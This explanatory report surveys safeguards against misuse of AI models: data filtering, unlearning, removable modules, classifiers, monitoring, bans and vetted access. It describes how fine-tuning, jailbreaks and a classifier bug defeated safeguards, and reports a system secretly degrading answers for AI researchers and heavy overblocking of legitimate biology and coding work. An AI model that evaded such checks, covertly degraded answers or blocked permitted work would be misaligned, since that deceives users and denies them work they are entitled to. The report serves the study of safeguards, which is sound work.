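Both kinds of training leave the dangerous knowledge in place because they score only the model's reply. To make a refusal likely, the weights need to change just enough for the model to recognise a type of request and respond differently. Erasing chemistry the model has already learned would take a much larger change, and nothing in the reward favours it. If the developer also penalises straying from the starting model, that discourages erasure. Safe completion even depends partly on the knowledge, since the model has to recognise dangerous details to leave them out.

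*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites evidence that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. Further training can test for this. If a model recovers a subject from far fewer examples than it would need to learn it from scratch, most of the knowledge was still there. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attempts to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

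### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by removing hazardous text before pre-training, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They wanted the models to know nothing about biology relevant to weapons, but used harmless knowledge from the same area as a stand-in so they could publish their results.

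The researchers built a list of suspicious terms by having an existing language model extract them from 24,453 scientific papers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the project, puts the list at about 6,000 terms and the training collection at over 400 million documents. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then judge which of the rest were hazardous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, 8.42 percent of the pre-training collection. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

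A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, the standard multiple-choice test of the withheld knowledge, by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated how likely each answer was without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

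Next, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million pieces of text from the hazardous area. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

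O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They think good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and papers cost another team over $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Their models were also weak by current standards, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would resist the attack for as long.

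The team also tried teaching models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the share of the knowledge that survived was

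$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect, with no significant loss in the other subjects tested. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which left little room for a large drop. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

Building a good filter proved hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of their classifiers at sorting artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used it only to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of harmful material than one trained without filtering. They think this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they used to compare the classifiers.

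Hazardous documents are also rare, which makes even an accurate filter wasteful. If a fraction $q$ of documents is hazardous, and the filter catches a share $R$ of those but also removes a share $F$ of the harmless ones, then the hazardous share of what it removes is

$$\frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)F}$$

If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1 percent of the rest, about 91 percent of what it discards will be harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when they set O'Brien's filter to catch 98 percent of the hazardous text, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The developer can loosen the filter and let dangerous material through, or tighten it and lose good material. In Anthropic's experiment, a tight filter harmed ordinary chemistry and biology first. *Open Problems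 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that web text comes in very many languages.

One remedy is to filter out individual words and pieces of words, as Rathi (2026) does in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, so that a useful article with one dangerous paragraph does not have to be removed entirely. In a test with medicine as the stand-in for a hazardous subject, this filtering increased the computation a model with 1.8 billion weights needed to learn medicine by a factor of about 7,000, while largely preserving its knowledge of related fields.

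### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to start again. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer fine-tunes the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while still doing well on everything else. One method, MaxEnt, maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text,

$$-\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of the next word $w$. Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely, so the model ends up with no idea how the text continues.

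Unlearned knowledge tends to come back. To measure how easily, Shilov and colleagues took small models trained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned each on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. A model that had never read the biology articles needed 85 million pieces of text. One that had read them and then gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed only 13 million, so most of the biology had evidently survived. Shilov and colleagues also cite studies that recovered unlearned knowledge with jailbreaks, rephrased questions, or fine-tuning on unrelated material. Unlearning has much the same weakness as refusal training, because in both cases fine-tuning makes a small change that spoils the output, and another small change can reverse it.

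### Removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn a hazardous subject in a part of the network that they can later remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with 800 million weights and added four small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. On virology papers, training always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the shared network only half the time. On ordinary text, training adjusted the shared network, usually with all the modules switched off, so that the network learned to work without them. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

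Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run produces 16 different models. Filtering would require a separate training run for each model.

Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the removed subjects remained by comparing each altered model with an ordinary one. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the altered model predicts text on it as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training, so lower is better. The modular model closely matched models trained on filtered data. It did better when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering lets unlabelled virology papers into the shared network, whereas in the modular design the virology module has already specialised by the time the model trains on them and seems to absorb much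 of their content.

Even 0.60 leaves a good deal of knowledge in the model. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which help with every subject, and that larger ones gain more from specialist text. Consistent with this, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, both filtering and the modular design removed more of the unwanted subject and resisted fine-tuning better. But the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million pieces of text, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They have not tested the method on frontier models or after post-training, which could blur the separation.

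### Where withholding knowledge fails

A model trained without hazardous knowledge can still use that knowledge if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and their filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages by itself.

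O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search turns up the information, the user could have searched without the model, so the uplift is limited. This is a good answer for isolated facts, but a weaker one when the hard part is understanding a paper or combining twenty of them, because a capable model can help with that even if it was not trained on them.

Filtering training data also works better for removing facts than for removing habits. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can become rude or compliant without training on any particular documents. Evidence from image generators seems to support this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering made a generator safer,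 but that fine-tuning it on attractive, entirely safe pictures then raised its rate of unsafe images by about 9 percentage points.

By the same reasoning, filtering should work better on a narrow field such as nerve-agent production than on software security. Roland and colleagues removed some cybersecurity knowledge, but they tested whether the model could predict the text of security papers, not whether it could find a bug. A developer could delete every such paper and still have a model that learned to spot memory errors from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method where dangerous and useful skills overlap substantially.

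Where filtering works, it withholds knowledge from everyone, including a virologist developing a vaccine. The developer can't restore that knowledge by changing a setting, as it could to turn off a refusal. But a filtered model can still use text it is given, and O'Brien and colleagues propose taking advantage of this by connecting the model to a database of the withheld material only when it is working for trusted users. Removable modules could serve the same purpose. Either approach would need a reliable way to decide whom to trust.

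### What developers disclose

OpenAI says in the documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss that it filtered harmful content from the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Shilov and colleagues also name Meta and Anthropic among developers that report filtering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the frontier developers that had mentioned filtering by August 2025 gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

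Some filtering of training data has little to do with weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detectors for specific harms to future training. Beam's developer put more work into training the model's behaviour. It trained a separate copy of the model only on safety, then trained the final model to learn from that copy and a more generally capable one.

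The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that competition and worries about copyright keep AI companies quiet about pre-training. Biderman thinks that they could certainly filter their data, but that outsiders cannot know whether they do. An outsider could investigate an open-weight model by fine-tuning it and seeing how fast the knowledge returns. If a model stays on the company's servers, a user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

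## Safeguards around the model: classifiers, monitoring and account bans

Refusal training and data filtering change the model itself. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also check its inputs and outputs, keep records, and close accounts. These safeguards leave the model as capable as before, so the developer can adjust them without retraining it and set them differently for different customers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, depends heavily on them. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, and differs only in its safeguards.

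### One request, from prompt to ban

Suppose someone asks Fable to write an exploit for a flaw in hospital records software. The company's access controls determine which safeguards apply, based on the account making the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, describes what happens next. A probe screens all traffic for signs that the subject is hacking. It is an automated check on the model's internal activity and uses very little computing power. Anything it flags goes to a classifier, in this case a separate language model trained for the purpose. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

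If the request passes, the model answers it or refuses because of its own training. The checks continue while it writes, since an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. If the system blocks the exchange, most users see a notice and get a reply from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then keeps the exchange, normally for 30 days. It searches these records for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an account asking for the pieces of an attack in separate conversations, and it can suspend the account. Monitoring of this general kind exposed the hackers and propagandists described in its threat reports.

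### When failure rates multiply

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this arrangement "defense in depth". No layer is perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them. It is tempting to multiply the layers' failure rates. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten, the product is one in 1,000. The correct formula for three layers is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = f_1 \times f_{2|1} \times f_{3|1,2}$$

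where $f_1$ is the share of harmful requests that get past the first layer, $f_{2|1}$ is the share of *those* that also get past the second, and $f_{3|1,2}$ is the share of what remains that gets past the third. This equals the simple product only if the layers fail independently. If a single disguise fools all three, the second and third terms are 1, and one harmful request in ten gets through, a hundred times more than the product suggests.

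*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison comes from research on accidents, where nobody is looking for the holes, but someone trying to defeat a safeguard will keep rewording a request until it gets through every layer.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect of each layer in turn, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model with no safeguards gave answers useful for causing harm to about 16 percent of the prompts. The share was probably this low because many attackers had reworded their questions so much that little harmful meaning was left. Refusal training reduced the share to 14 percent, a classifier on the requests to 2 percent, and a second classifier on the answers to 0.5 percent.

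Refusal training let through seven in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The input classifier let through one in seven of those, and the output classifier let through one in four of the attacks that got past both earlier layers. Each rate applies only to what the previous layer missed, so it already accounts for any overlap between the layers. The rates also depend on the order of the layers, and the output classifier might have let through a larger or smaller share if it came first.

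A developer can make layers of safeguards less likely to miss the same attacks by having them examine different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, which uses the guarded model's internal activity, with separate classifiers that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the probe and the classifiers had learned from the same kind of examples, so both could still miss a kind of request absent from those examples.

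### Training a classifier from written rules

Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, and genuine requests for help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples. They started with a written constitution, as in constitutional AI, but used it to train the classifier that checks the model rather than the model itself.

The constitution lists both permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden subjects tends to block anything that resembles them.

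A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then used software to translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a subject even when the wording hid it. They also used a model to generate new attacks. They then added harmless text and fine-tuned one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers.

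While the model is still writing an answer, the output classifier estimates after each piece of text how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. In an early test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more pieces of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The fault was in the software that acted on the classifier's scores, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

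The first prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds and trained a new version on a smaller model to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against refusal training alone, and less than 5 percent with the classifiers. Software assembled these attempts, mostly from known techniques, so the results are weaker evidence about people who adapt to the defenses they meet.

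On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing power than running it alone.

### A cheaper version

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, set out to reduce that cost. They first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and answer together, because some answers look innocent to a reader who has not seen the question. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but cost half as much again as the older system. They then put a cheaper check in front of it, so that the expensive one would run only on suspicious traffic. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

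$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $q$ the share of traffic that the first passes on. In one version the first check was a small language model costing about a third as much as the second, and it passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so $C$ was about $0.43\,c_2$.

In the final version, a probe replaced it. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model produces these numbers anyway, so $c_1$ is almost zero. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which makes $C$ about $0.055\,c_2$.

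| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the final system with the exchange classifier; the saving over the older system is about 29-fold. If the older system added 24 percent to the cost of running a model, the final one would add less than 1 percent, so cost is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked.

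The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the previous year's 0.38 percent, but their rebuilt version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Most of the difference may therefore come from changes in rules, thresholds and traffic rather than the new design.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. They cover distillation because a company that copied Fable's abilities could release them without safeguards. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests in all of these areas to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

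A fallback is more useful to an honest person than a refusal, and it limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do. In Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently that the company treated the model's performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and concluded that it added no uplift over the older model. But Opus 4.8 is also capable, and came close to Mythos Preview in the Windows tests described earlier. The fallback therefore limits the risk added by releasing a stronger model, but doesn't reduce any risk the weaker one already posed.

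After restoring Fable 5 in July, following a suspension under US export controls, Anthropic published the categories behind its cyber classifier.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
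| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs | allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Blocking the whole group avoids guessing at either from the text, but it also blocks this work for every professional penetration tester. The cyber classifier does not cover fraud that involves no malware, though Anthropic uses other classifiers for some of it.

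Much of the low-risk group falls in what Anthropic calls the safety margin, meaning requests that the company sets its classifiers to block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation explains why a developer might do this. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of answering a harmful request and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

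$$p > \frac{c}{c+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 blocked requests are harmless. A fallback that still gives the user an answer makes blocking a harmless request less bad, which justifies blocking even more.

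The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. If a trick makes any request look slightly safer to the classifier than it is, a classifier with no margin would let through requests just over the line into real harm, but one with a wide margin would mostly let through requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. How well the margin protects against better tricks needs to be tested.

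### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests, like hazardous documents in training data, are rare, so most of a classifier's alarms are false even if it is accurate. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Of 100,000 requests, it will flag

$$99{,}999 \times 0.005 \approx 500$$

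harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones. That is about 500 harmless requests for each malicious one, so a flagged request has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being malicious. These figures are invented, and the true share of malicious requests is unknown, but the result hardly depends on how many attacks the classifier catches. If it caught all of them, there would still be 500 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

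At 100 million requests a day, the hypothetical classifier would raise half a million false alarms daily. No company could have people read them all, and banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. A flag is enough to justify sending one request to a weaker model, because a mistake there does little harm. The developer needs more evidence before banning an account.

Repeated flags can provide stronger evidence that an account belongs to an attacker. Suppose one account in 100,000 does. If flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by the classifier's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, or $0.95/0.005 = 190$. The probability is then 0.2 percent after one flag, 27 percent after two and 99 percent after three. But false alarms are rarely independent, since a programmer whose work resembles hacking will trigger the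 classifier repeatedly. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the account is doing as well as how often it was flagged.

Flagging even a small share of requests could produce the "fewer than 5 percent of sessions" figure. If the classifiers flagged 0.25 percent of requests at random, a session of 20 requests would have a $1 - 0.9975^{20}$, or 4.9 percent, chance of at least one fallback. In practice, fallbacks are concentrated among certain users, so someone writing a novel might never see one, while a biologist might see one in almost every session.

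### What the false positives cost

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay it by weeks or months. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the model had become nearly unusable for basic questions in areas like biology.

Part of the difficulty is that medicine often involves dangerous substances. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked all work on such toxins would have blocked their research.

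The cyber classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *False Positives*, an article on the site it-daily, reports that work in C, C++ and Rust was affected most, and that words such as "hook" or "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could trigger a block or a fallback. In some cases, even a request to find unused lines of code caused a switch to another model.

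The safeguards also affected researchers' tests of the model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, interventions reduced Fable 5's score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 percent for those that went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The overall score was 22.0 percent. If that is a simple average over tasks, about 15 percent of them went to Opus 4.8, three times the share Anthropic reported for customer sessions.

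Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

### Hidden restrictions

In one area, Anthropic did not tell users when a safeguard applied. Fortune (2026) reported that when people asked Fable 5 for help developing advanced AI models, the system could, by design, weaken its answers in a way that was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

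AI researchers objected strongly, and within days Anthropic apologised and said it would make these restrictions visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed this but would have preferred the company to drop the restrictions.

Secretly weakening some of a model's answers affects more than the small share of traffic involved, because anyone who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was weakened deliberately. Safety testers would have particular reason to worry, since their results might reflect the hidden safeguard instead of the model.

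Secrecy has a practical advantage. An attacker may not notice a subtly bad answer, but one who sees a fallback notice knows the attempt failed and can try another wording. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. But when safeguards are visible, users can help correct mistakes by reporting wrongly flagged requests in Anthropic's apps or, if they are API customers, by filing an appeal.

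### Fewer false positives

In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85 percent. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. People could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and most textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development.

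Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows the new version to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. Writing exploits is still prohibited. A request that the old rules correctly blocked can now count as a false positive, so the 60 percent does not measure how much better the classifier became at telling allowed requests from prohibited ones.

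Safeguards still make a model less useful for some legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. They are the same model, so most of the gap presumably comes from tasks that the classifiers handed to Opus 4.8. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 also blocked more defensive coding work than Opus 5 did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards.

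### Did detection hold?

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but that change alone also makes the classifier miss more attacks. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error. Either change can lower the number of fallbacks, so a drop doesn't show which one happened. To find out, someone has to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and compare how many each catches.

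Anthropic's announcement of the August change says only that the company checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology. It gives no catch rate for either version. According to Anthropic, the drop in fallbacks came mostly from everyday questions, which makes a large loss of detection less likely but does not rule it out.

The evidence for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is better. Anthropic tested them on a set of harmful exchanges and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught essentially everything in it. This is reassuring about plain requests, but the test cannot be used to rank classifiers that all pass it completely, and Anthropic created both the test and the safeguards. Harder examples and attacks by people trying to get past the safeguards would be more informative.

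### Records and privacy

Classifiers that judge one conversation at a time are poorly suited to catching an attacker who spreads a project over many, as the weapons group in Yemen did with its rocket software. Connecting the conversations later requires storing them, which puts the developer's interest in catching misuse in conflict with its customers' interest in privacy.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data or use it for anything but safety, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". It wanted the records to help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread across many requests, and false positives.

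For a hospital or a law firm, this means that confidential material stays on another company's computers for a month, where a hacker might steal it or a court might demand it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic keeps some data for longer than 30 days. Forrester also worries that the government could gain a view into safety monitoring, because a White House order had set up a voluntary system for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Sharing a model does not mean sharing customers' conversations, so this is a concern about where the practice might lead.

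By September Anthropic had changed course with a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. Anthropic worked on the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

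This solves much of the privacy problem, but it relies on the customer to investigate itself. That is reasonable if the danger is a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch them too, but less reasonable if the customer itself is misusing the model. Until the new system is running, Anthropic also can't search zero-retention customers' past conversations for attacks spread over several weeks, because it doesn't store them. Presumably it judges these customers to be low-risk, but low-risk customers are also attractive targets for account thieves.

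### What a ban achieves

Suspending an account stops all activity on it and makes the attacker start again. The effect depends on how quickly the developer notices the misuse and how hard it is to get another account. If each harmful request has a 20 percent chance of leading to an immediate ban, an account lasts five such requests on average. Someone who needs one answer will probably get it, but someone who needs 500 will go through about 100 accounts, and opening that many may itself look suspicious.

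That is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but a manageable expense for an organisation. Anthropic says that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. As part of its response, from September 1 it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Such edits had been a publicly documented way to extract that reasoning. The restriction applies to every new account, including those the company has not identified as fake.

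Bans also do little to stop people who can get access elsewhere, like the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research. If an attacker is using stolen access keys, as the French-speaking activist did, a ban closes the victim's account and the attacker can switch to another key.

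## Access: deciding who may use the full capability

A ban takes effect only after someone has tried to misuse a model. Developers can also offer trusted access, which means vetting people beforehand and giving those who pass capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. Vetting can help distinguish a hospital's software maintainer from an extortionist even if both send exactly the same request, which a classifier can't do.

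### What a credential adds

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the general case for access controls. Safeguards that consider a user's purpose mostly infer it from what the user writes, and an attacker can lie. An attacker can also split a project into harmless-looking questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise. A developer that judged by content alone could stop this only by refusing ordinary questions about immunology.

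Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and checking whether the user has the credential for that category. Most subjects would need no credential. For the risky ones, a third party would verify the user's work email address and ask someone with authority at the institution to confirm the affiliation. The system would tell users without the credential what they need, let borderline answers through but log them for review, and refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

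In terms of Bayes' rule, an identical request leaves the odds that the sender is an attacker unchanged, but a credential multiplies them by

$$\frac{P(v \mid A)}{P(v \mid D)}$$

where $v$ means that the sender has the credential, and $A$ and $D$ stand for attacker and defender as before. Suppose again that one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, and that half of the honest senders can get the credential but only one attacker in 100 can. The odds fall 50-fold, to about one attacker for every 50,000 honest people with the credential. But among those without it there are still about 500 honest people for each attacker, and the system turns them all away.

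The paper's title overstates the case by saying that access controls *will* solve the dilemma. Wybitul ran no experiments and accepts that the choice of credentials, privacy and unequal access all need more work. A credential also shows who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. The system still relies on a classifier to recognise advanced virology in an answer, so someone who disguises the subject well enough never reaches the identity check. Wybitul proposes storing the virology knowledge in a module inside the model that triggers the check whenever it switches on, but this was still untested in large models at the time. A developer can avoid the classifier's weakness by giving only vetted people access to the model, as Anthropic did at first.

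### Project Glasswing and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic thought its safeguards were too weak for a general release of Mythos Preview, so it gave the model only to a group of security teams and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had about 50 partners by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chose the partners, and other organisations had no systematic way to apply. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

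Glasswing was also the first step of a staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and widens access as its safeguards improve. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Glasswing partners could then upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The biology and chemistry safeguards stayed on because repairing operating systems doesn't require help with virology.

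Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers from life-science organisations, while leaving the cyber safeguards in place. Separating permissions by field limits what a thief could do with any one account. By August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. The terms had also changed by September. In June Anthropic had spoken of removing the safeguards, but in September it described Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards adapted to professional research.

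OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, and its published terms limit customers to the research in their approved application, such as work on vaccines or diagnostics.

### Verified defenders

Security professionals have more ways to get access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many of them were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company replaced a single level of access with three in October.

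| Permission | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team | organisations, for up to 75 users | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized | organisations, for up to 25 users | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
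| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | organisations, governments and individual adults | fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | organisations | fewer refusals from the newest general models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with a separate approval | a stronger specialised model |

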